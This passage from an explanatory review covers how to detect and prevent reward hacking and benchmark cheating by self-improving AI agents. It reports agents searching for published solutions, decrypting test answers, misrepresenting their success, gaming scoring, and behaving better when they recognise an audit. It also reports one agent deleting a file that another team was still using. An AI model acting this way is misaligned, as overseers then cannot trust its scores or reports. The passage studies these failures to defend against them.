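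*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts this line of work to agents that keep or reject their own modifications. It distinguishes three reasons why an update that brings no real gain can pass a reused test. The system may have picked the luckiest of several candidates, it may have run so many tests that one was bound to give a false pass, or earlier results may have shaped the candidate to suit the test. Standard statistical corrections address the first two problems but assume that nobody used the test data to design the candidate.

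The REUSE method compares each candidate with the current version on the same tasks and counts only the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails. A candidate that is no better should win at most half of these on average. Luck alone would produce at least 22 wins out of 30 only 0.8% of the time.

The agent learns only which candidate, if any, the system accepted. Each possible history of such decisions would have led it to propose different candidates, so Sun and colleagues divide the permitted risk of error among the tests in all those histories. In round t, after p accepted updates and with K candidates per round, each candidate's share is

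δ = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)],

where α is the total permitted risk and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to spread p acceptances over the earlier rounds. With α at 5% and eight candidates per round, δ is about 0.16% in the first round, so 22 wins out of 30 wouldn't be enough. In round 10, after two accepted updates, it is about 2 in a billion.

The test becomes less sensitive as it is reused over successive rounds. The smallest improvement that the method can reliably detect is about √(2d · ln(2/δ) / n), where n is the number of tasks and d is the share on which the two versions differ. With 2,000 tasks and a difference on 10% of them, this threshold is 2.7 percentage points in the first round and 4.5 by round 10. Using 10,000 tasks would lower the round 10 threshold to 2.0 points.

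Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a system that tried to improve a program for predicting forest types. They did 30 runs of 200 rounds for each of two test sizes. To see whether each accepted update was a real gain, they checked it on a separate set of 50,000 examples that no method could use. Other acceptance rules had up to 20.7% false acceptances, while REUSE had none among roughly 270 accepted updates. With a test of 2,000 examples, REUSE improved the program's accuracy by 7.02 points.

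However, the results don't show that accounting for every history was necessary. A simpler rule that divided the risk equally among all possible tests also had no false acceptances. It improved accuracy by only 2.35 points with the smaller test, probably because it was much stricter than REUSE at the start, when the largest gains were available. A system that just kept the best-looking candidate accepted 75 useless or harmful updates but still gained 7.04 points. False acceptances seem to have done little lasting damage on this task, though they would make a log of the agent's progress misleading.

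The guarantee also requires that the hidden tasks be a random sample of the agent's future work, and that nothing about them leaks except the decisions. Sun and colleagues note that real benchmarks often show less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. A builder who can't meet these conditions can still record how many decisions each hidden test has influenced, replace its tasks periodically, and reserve a final set for a single use.

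### How much cheating auditors miss

Methods for detecting cheating also make errors. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an individual review of 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution, so only 26.1% of attempts passed honestly. Earlier audits of the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful attempts. Those audits covered different models and counted different things, so careful review doesn't explain the whole gap, but a low figure from a quick search of logs is weak evidence that cheating is rare.

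Long runs are hard for model auditors to check. Meta's HackBench contains 169 records of research agents, with an average of 264 commands each, and the median record has just one command that cheats. 杨 (2026) reports in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* that the best model scored an F1 of 64.88 out of 100 at identifying the cheating commands. F1 combines the share of cheating commands that an auditor finds with the share of its accusations that are correct, so a score of 65 could mean that it misses about a third of the cheating commands and that about a third of its accusations are wrong. Deciding only whether a run contains any cheating should be easier. *EvilGenie* (2025), which used programming problems, found that a model judge was highly effective in clear cases and that hidden tests added little.

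*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into computer tasks so that a program can record when an agent takes one. This removes most of the doubt about whether cheating occurred, but it counts only the shortcuts that someone thought to plant. Builders can also use these tasks to measure how often their auditors notice known cheating.

The correction formula also works with the detector in place of the grader. If a detector flags 2% of all runs, including 60% of cheating runs and 1% of honest ones, the true rate of cheating is (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01), or about 1.7%. If it flags 2% of honest runs, the overall flag rate of 2% is no evidence of cheating, because honest runs alone would produce it. When cheating is rare, even a small rate of false positives can account for most of the flagged runs.

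### When the agent recognises the audit

A capable model may notice that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the test's answers, which inflates a score. A model that recognises an audit for cheating may instead behave better than usual, and the audit would then underestimate how much it cheats.

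*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested whether models cheat less when told they are in a benchmark. It used a honeypot, a staged task that offers an obvious chance to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

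The 34% could be too low. If Fable 5.2 had already recognised the test in half of the runs without the sentence, and cheated in 7% of those, it must have cheated in 61% of the others to average 34%. But the sentence may also have worked as a hint to behave well, which would lower cheating without changing whether the model thought it was being tested. The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

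Other evidence suggests that recognising a test affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, this figure doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney*, which placed honeypots in working codebases, found that awareness usually suppressed scheming, though some models schemed even when they recognised the test.

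In early December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan released results from a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). One agent assigned to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

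The large differences are evidence that some developers have greatly reduced cheating in situations like these. But each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a rate of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheats in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. That would matter a great deal to someone whose work resembles that scenario. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which prevents a model from memorising them but not from recognising that it is being tested.

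Rankings also vary between tests. Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1% on Gray Swan's scenarios, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). On the honeypots in peralice's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. In a flawed task from an ordinary coding benchmark, Fable 5.2 exploited the scoring by moving an unusual amount of work outside the part the test measured. A low rate in staged tests therefore can't replace an audit of an agent's own training tasks.

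A builder can estimate how much recognising a test affects an agent's behaviour by running the same task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and comparing the rates. Builders can also study real work instead of staging tasks. Zhang and the team at Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. An audit of self-assigned labels can avoid staged tasks too. If the auditors choose rollouts only after the agent has finished and labelled them, the agent can't find any sign in a rollout that someone will check it.

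## Adding outside evidence during training

Builders can use independent checks to detect when a self-grading loop has gone wrong, and they can also use the same evidence in training. They can include it in the reward, use it to choose training examples, or use it to decide when to stop. Outside evidence is usually scarce, so builders also need to know how little is enough. That amount has varied widely across experiments, from true answers on 1% of prompts to a trusted verifier on every second training step, which Egashira and colleagues needed to prevent collapse.

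### True answers for a few prompts

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on an evaluator's replies to general questions about its work, which they call meta-questions. In their method, RLME, the model first solves a problem. An evaluator then reads the problem, the solution and the final answer, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to "Yes". With several evaluators and questions, it becomes

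r = Σ_j v_j Σ_k w_k log p_jk,

where p_jk is the probability that evaluator j gives the desired reply to question k, and the builder sets the weights v and w. Training compares each reward with the average for six rollouts but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

At first, Qwen3-4B-Base learned about as well from its own evaluations as a copy did from correct answers. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from about 30% to over 90%. Adding a second evaluation question about length nearly halved the length of its solutions without a significant loss of accuracy.

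When Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to get a "Yes" for wrong solutions by filling them with empty assurances that the answer had to be right, or by repeating the final answer over and over. Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators, three of them frozen models from other families, made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the sharp drop in accuracy.

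For a fraction of the training prompts, the team showed the evaluator the correct answer before questioning it. Accuracy remained stable when this fraction was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that prompts that include the true answer anchor the evaluator's notion of correctness. Using the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" as the reward may also help, because it penalizes very low probabilities heavily. Suppose a persuasive phrase raises that probability from 0.90 to 0.99, which adds about 0.095 to the reward. An evaluator that can see the true answer might give a wrong solution a probability of 0.0001 and a correct one 0.99, a difference of 9.2 in reward. If 1% of prompts include the true answer, a persuasive wrong solution gains an average of 0.99 × 0.095 = 0.094 from the phrase and loses an average of 0.01 × 9.2 = 0.092 when the evaluator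 sees the answer. At 10%, the loss would be more than ten times the gain.

This explanation is untested, but it would also account for why the results differ from those of Egashira and colleagues. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so a step with their trusted verifier counted for no more than any other step. The 1% figure comes from one small model on easy problems and may not hold elsewhere.

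The true answer should go only to the evaluator. In another experiment, the team included it in the solving model's prompt, then replaced it with a random answer at test time. Models rewarded for correct answers had learned to justify whatever answer they saw. A meta-question about whether the solution followed logically from the problem largely prevented this, and accuracy with random answers stayed above 80%.

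Meta-questions can also complement labels. The team trained a model on reading-comprehension questions with true answers and added a question about whether the text supported the answer. This raised accuracy from 61.8% with labels alone to 70.4% on FaithEval, which tests whether models answer from a text that contradicts what they learned in training. But it lowered average accuracy on the eight reading datasets from 62.1% to 57.0%. On one of them, DROP, accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%, below the untrained model's 33.3%. Builders who combine rewards therefore need to check each kind of task separately.

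### Using a proof to confirm the vote

Some tasks have an automatic check that is too slow to run on every rollout. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) checks only the most common answer. The model being trained produces eight rollouts for a mathematics problem, and a program finds their most common answer. One outside model translates the problem and this answer into Lean, another checks that the translation keeps the meaning, and a third tries up to 16 times to prove the translated statement. If any attempt succeeds, rollouts with that answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

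If no proof appears, the answer may be wrong, or the translation or the proof search may have failed. The team compared several ways of handling these cases. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general tasks.

| Reward when no proof is found | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| JURY-RL's fallback | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Nothing for any rollout | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
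| Reward for a random answer | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| Reward for the most common answer | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| *Majority voting without proofs* | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| *True labels* | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

JURY-RL's fallback withholds support from the unproved answer and compares the remaining rollouts with each other. If α is the share of rollouts that gave the most common answer, the rewards are

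- for the most common answer, −cα + cα²
- for any other answer, α(z − z̄) + cα².

Here z is the share of the other non-majority rollouts that agree with this one, z̄ is the average of z, and c is 0.01. The rewards always add up to zero.

Suppose four of eight rollouts give answer A, three give B and one gives C, and no proof of A is found. Each A then earns −0.0025, each B about +0.086 and C about −0.25. The fallback keeps the model from settling on an unproved answer, but it promotes B and penalises C far more than A without adding any evidence about which answer is correct.

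Rewarding the most common answer when no proof appears should be identical to majority voting, because the most common answer then earns 1 with or without a proof. Yet in the table, the two methods' scores differ by 4.4 points for Qwen3 and 7.3 for Qwen2.5. Either the setups differed in a way that the formulas don't capture, or two runs with the same reward can end this far apart. If runs can vary this much, this fallback's lead of 0.7 to 1.9 points over giving no reward could be chance. The close match with true labels is more convincing because it appeared in all three models.

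Lean is strict, but a system that relies on it can still accept wrong answers. Chen and colleagues found that 84.5% of the answers Lean accepted were correct, and the errors probably came from mistakes in translation. Lean accepted 88.0% of the correct answers. A language-model judge accepted 96.1% of them, but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were correct.

The method uses no human labels, but it relies on three checking models with about 32 billion parameters each, far more than the models they helped train. Checking initially added about 200 seconds to a 100-second training step, though the extra time shrank as the system reused stored results. The method can also check a smaller share of hard problems, since the translator produced valid Lean for 95.4% of MATH-500 problems but only 66.7% of problems from the AIME 2025 competition.

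### Why a poor checker can help as a weight

A less reliable checker can still improve a vote. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a verifier model writes a short Python program for each rollout to recompute the answer. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, that rollout counts as several votes, usually five. The answer with the most votes becomes the label.

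For the three models examined, only 25% to 39% of the rollouts the verifier approved were correct, but most rollouts were wrong to begin with. For one model, 39.4% of approved rollouts were correct, the verifier approved 51.5% of the correct ones, and 73.2% of its verdicts were right. These figures imply that about 21 in 100 rollouts were correct. The verifier approved about 11 of those 21 and 17 of the 79 wrong ones, so a correct rollout was more than twice as likely to pass as a wrong one. J, the difference between the two approval rates, is about 0.30.

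Evidence this weak should change the result only when the vote is close. Suppose each rollout the verifier approves counts as five votes and every other rollout counts as one. If a wrong answer has 7 rollouts, 1 of them approved, and the correct answer has 6, 3 of them approved, the correct answer wins by 18 votes to 11. If the correct answer has 12 of 16 rollouts, but the verifier's programs crash on all 12 and it approves a single wrong rollout, the correct answer still wins by 12 votes to 5. A filter that discards unapproved rollouts would instead choose the wrong answer by 1 vote to 0. In the experiments, every weight above 1 generally helped, while filtering was less reliable.

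Weighted voting beat ordinary voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. On AIME 2024, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 15.8% to 20.8% and Llama-3.2-3B's from 13.3% to 17.1%. Most other gains were smaller, and many were within the variation between runs, but weighted voting is unlikely to have won all 15 comparisons by chance. In a test on logic puzzles, where a constraint solver replaced Python, ordinary voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while weighted voting raised it to 78.5%.

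The benefit depends on what the verifier's programs calculate. When a model with 0.5 billion parameters did the checking, average accuracy fell to 14.3%, from 15.7% with ordinary voting. Some of its programs just printed the rollout's own answer, so the two matched. Such programs add no outside evidence, so a builder should read a sample of the verifier's programs before trusting their output.

### Choosing which labels to buy

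When people have to supply the answers, a builder can save money by labelling only the most useful problems. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, measure a label's value by how much it would change the training update. Let A be the list of GRPO scores the rollouts would receive with the true answer, and Ã the list they receive from the vote. The label's value is the distance between the two lists, ‖A − Ã‖, which the team calls the corrective advantage gap.

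In one example, the most common answer among eight rollouts is 3, which appears twice, while the correct answer, 6, appears once. Scoring the rollouts by majority vote gives the two that answered 3 an advantage of +1.73 each and the others −0.58. Scoring them by the correct answer would give the one correct rollout +2.65 and the others −0.38. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of advantages is 4.41.

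If the vote is right, the gap is zero and the label changes nothing. If no rollout is correct, the gap is 2.83, because the label cancels a false reward but there is no correct rollout to reward. The gap reaches its maximum for eight rollouts, 5.66, when every rollout gives either the popular wrong answer or the correct one, so that the vote rewards all the wrong rollouts and none of the correct ones.

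Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so the method, called CARE, has to predict it. It uses two small neural networks, which read the spread of answers, the length of the responses and the model's internal state. For each batch of problems:

1. One network estimates the probability that the vote is right. The system keeps the voted labels it trusts most, usually for 10% to 25% of the problems, and reduces their weight when it is less sure.
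2. For the remaining problems, the other network estimates how many rollouts outside the majority are correct, which gives an expected gap.
3. The system buys true answers for the problems with the largest expected gaps, up to 20% of the batch.
4. It leaves all other problems out of the update.

Both networks keep learning from the labels the system obtains. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and on a set of logic puzzles.

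| Labels used | Maths, 1.7B | Maths, 4B | Maths, 8B | Logic, 4B | Logic, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% | 26.3% | 9.4% |
| Random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| CARE, 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% | 85.3% | 91.0% |
| All true labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% | 90.2% | 92.7% |

Labeling a random 20% of problems was barely better than training on votes alone and didn't prevent collapse, while CARE remained stable and came close to full supervision in most cases. However, the comparison changes two things at once, because the random version also trained on votes, many of them wrong, for the other 80% of problems, whereas CARE discarded more than half of each batch.

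Discarding bad votes seems to matter a great deal. The version that chose problems to label at random improved when Wang and colleagues trained it only on the labels it had obtained. The 4B model scored just 35.0% when votes supplied the remaining labels, even with problems chosen by the true gap, which is impossible in practice. Choosing which problems to label also helps, since CARE did worse when it chose at random among the problems with doubtful votes. A builder without the time to train two networks can still get part of the benefit by leaving out doubtful votes.

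The budget is also slightly larger than it sounds, because training made two passes through about 17,400 problems and the system made a new selection each time. It could therefore have obtained labels for up to 40% of the problems.

### What stabilisers without outside evidence can do

Other methods try to prevent collapse without outside labels or tools. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests two of them and a combination. One pairs each question with a rephrased copy and uses the majority answer to each as the label for the other. If the majority answer is "12" for the original and "15" for the copy, training rewards "15" on the original and "12" on the copy. An answer that depends on the wording therefore earns less reward.

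In the other version, a slow-moving teacher supplies the votes. The teacher is a copy of the model whose weights follow the policy's at a distance:

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × current policy.

If α were fixed at 0.99, the teacher would need about 69 steps to move halfway toward a policy that had changed once and then stayed the same. This lag keeps a sudden bad habit from immediately changing the labels that reward it. In the experiments, α varied so that the teacher moved quickly at first and then more slowly.

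Both versions trained more stably than ordinary voting in the team's experiments. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 93.7% on GSM8K when trained with rephrased questions, compared with 89.8% with voting and 87.3% with true labels. That result is probably weak evidence about reasoning. The untrained model scored 72.4% on the harder MATH-500 but only 27.8% on GSM8K, so much of the gain likely came from presenting answers in the expected form. On MATH-500, true labels led with 82.6%, compared with 81.4% for the two methods combined, 81.2% for rephrased questions alone and 80.8% for the slow teacher alone.

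Co-rewarding did less well in a separate comparison, where Chen and colleagues tested it alongside JURY-RL. Co-rewarding beat majority voting by 2.1 points on Qwen3-1.7B but scored slightly lower than majority voting on the other two models.

These methods can't correct a mistake that all their views share. Suppose a model calculates that a 100-metre fence with a post every 10 metres needs 10 posts, when it needs 11. If the rephrased question is about trees along a path, the model will probably answer 10 again, and each wrong answer will confirm the other. A slow teacher that starts with the same error will confirm it too. As in ordinary voting, a model could also earn full marks by giving the same answer to every question. With a slow teacher, this would work only once the teacher gave that answer too. Rephrasing and slow teachers make this collapse harder to reach, but the reward doesn't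 penalise it.

Self-penalties, which reduce the reward when the model's own answers look unreliable, have the same limit. They can weaken training on a question with a split vote, but they can't distinguish 15 out of 16 rollouts agreeing on a wrong answer from 15 agreeing on the right one. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that without an external signal, stabilisers delay collapse but can't correct a consensus that is consistently wrong. The delay is still useful if someone uses it to check the results.

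### Spending a fixed labelling budget

Suppose a builder can obtain 1,000 true answers. The numbers below are illustrative, but the order matters, because a builder who uses every answer for training can't tell when to stop.

1. **Reserve labels for measurement.** Keep 400 for monitoring and 200 for a single final test. Choose both sets at random from the intended kind of task, and never train on them.
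2. **Look for a cheaper check.** This could be a proof, a calculation or, for a simulated robot, resetting the objects that the instruction doesn't name. Use 100 labels on random training problems to measure how often the check and the vote are wrong. If the check rarely passes wrong answers, let it decide the reward. If it is only somewhat better than chance, use it as a weight.
3. **Match the training set to the remaining 300 labels.** That is 20% of 1,500 problems, but only 2% of 15,000. Unless a pilot shows that fewer labels are enough, a smaller set is safer, and voting is also more stable on small sets.
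4. **Buy labels where they will change the update.** Favour problems where the vote looks doubtful but some of the other rollouts may be right. Leave out problems with doubtful votes and no label. Don't use these targeted labels to estimate the overall error rate, because they over-represent difficult cases.
5. **Monitor at fixed intervals.** Every 20 steps, record the training reward and the accuracy on the 400 monitoring questions. Save the policy and everything that helps to grade it.

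The builder should write the stopping rule before training starts. A reasonable rule is to stop if monitoring accuracy is at least 4 points below its best value at two checks in a row. If two checkpoints differ on 10% of the 400 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so noise alone is unlikely to produce a 4-point drop at any single check. Requiring two such drops reduces false alarms from repeated checking. If the reward keeps rising while accuracy stays flat, or the model starts giving nearly every question the same answer, the builder should pause and inspect the highest-scoring rollouts without waiting for accuracy to fall.

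Gupta and Joshi describe a study of self-generated rewards in which models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and newly learned to solve only 0.7%, while their average accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose. Because average accuracy can miss such losses, the builder should sample several answers to each monitoring question and count the questions that the starting model could sometimes solve but the new one never does.

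After stopping, the builder should go back to the checkpoint with the best monitoring accuracy. The builder should also roll back the evaluator, any networks that choose labels and the state of the optimiser, and discard voted labels produced since that point. Rentschler and Roberts point out that early stopping leaves the evaluator's weakness in place, so resuming with the same reward will probably lead to the same collapse. Before resuming, the builder should find out what the bad rollouts had in common, then repair the evaluator or add true answers for similar cases. If training collapses again, it is safer to keep the best checkpoint and run the final test on it once.

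Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole, and the evidence for its parts comes mainly from small models working on mathematics:

| Part of the procedure | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|
| True answers for 1% or 10% of prompts | One 4B model on grade-school mathematics |
| Proof of the most common answer | Models from 1.7B to 7B, trained only on mathematics |
| Unreliable checker as a weight | Models up to 4B on mathematics, and one 1.5B model on logic puzzles |
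| Targeted labels, with doubtful votes left out | Models up to 8B on mathematics and logic puzzles |
| Division of the budget, 4-point stopping rule and full rollback | Not tested |

Builders of coding agents and robots should treat the 20% figure as a starting point for a pilot. One rollout can take hours and fail in ways that a single final answer doesn't reveal, so each label may cost more and give less information about what went wrong.
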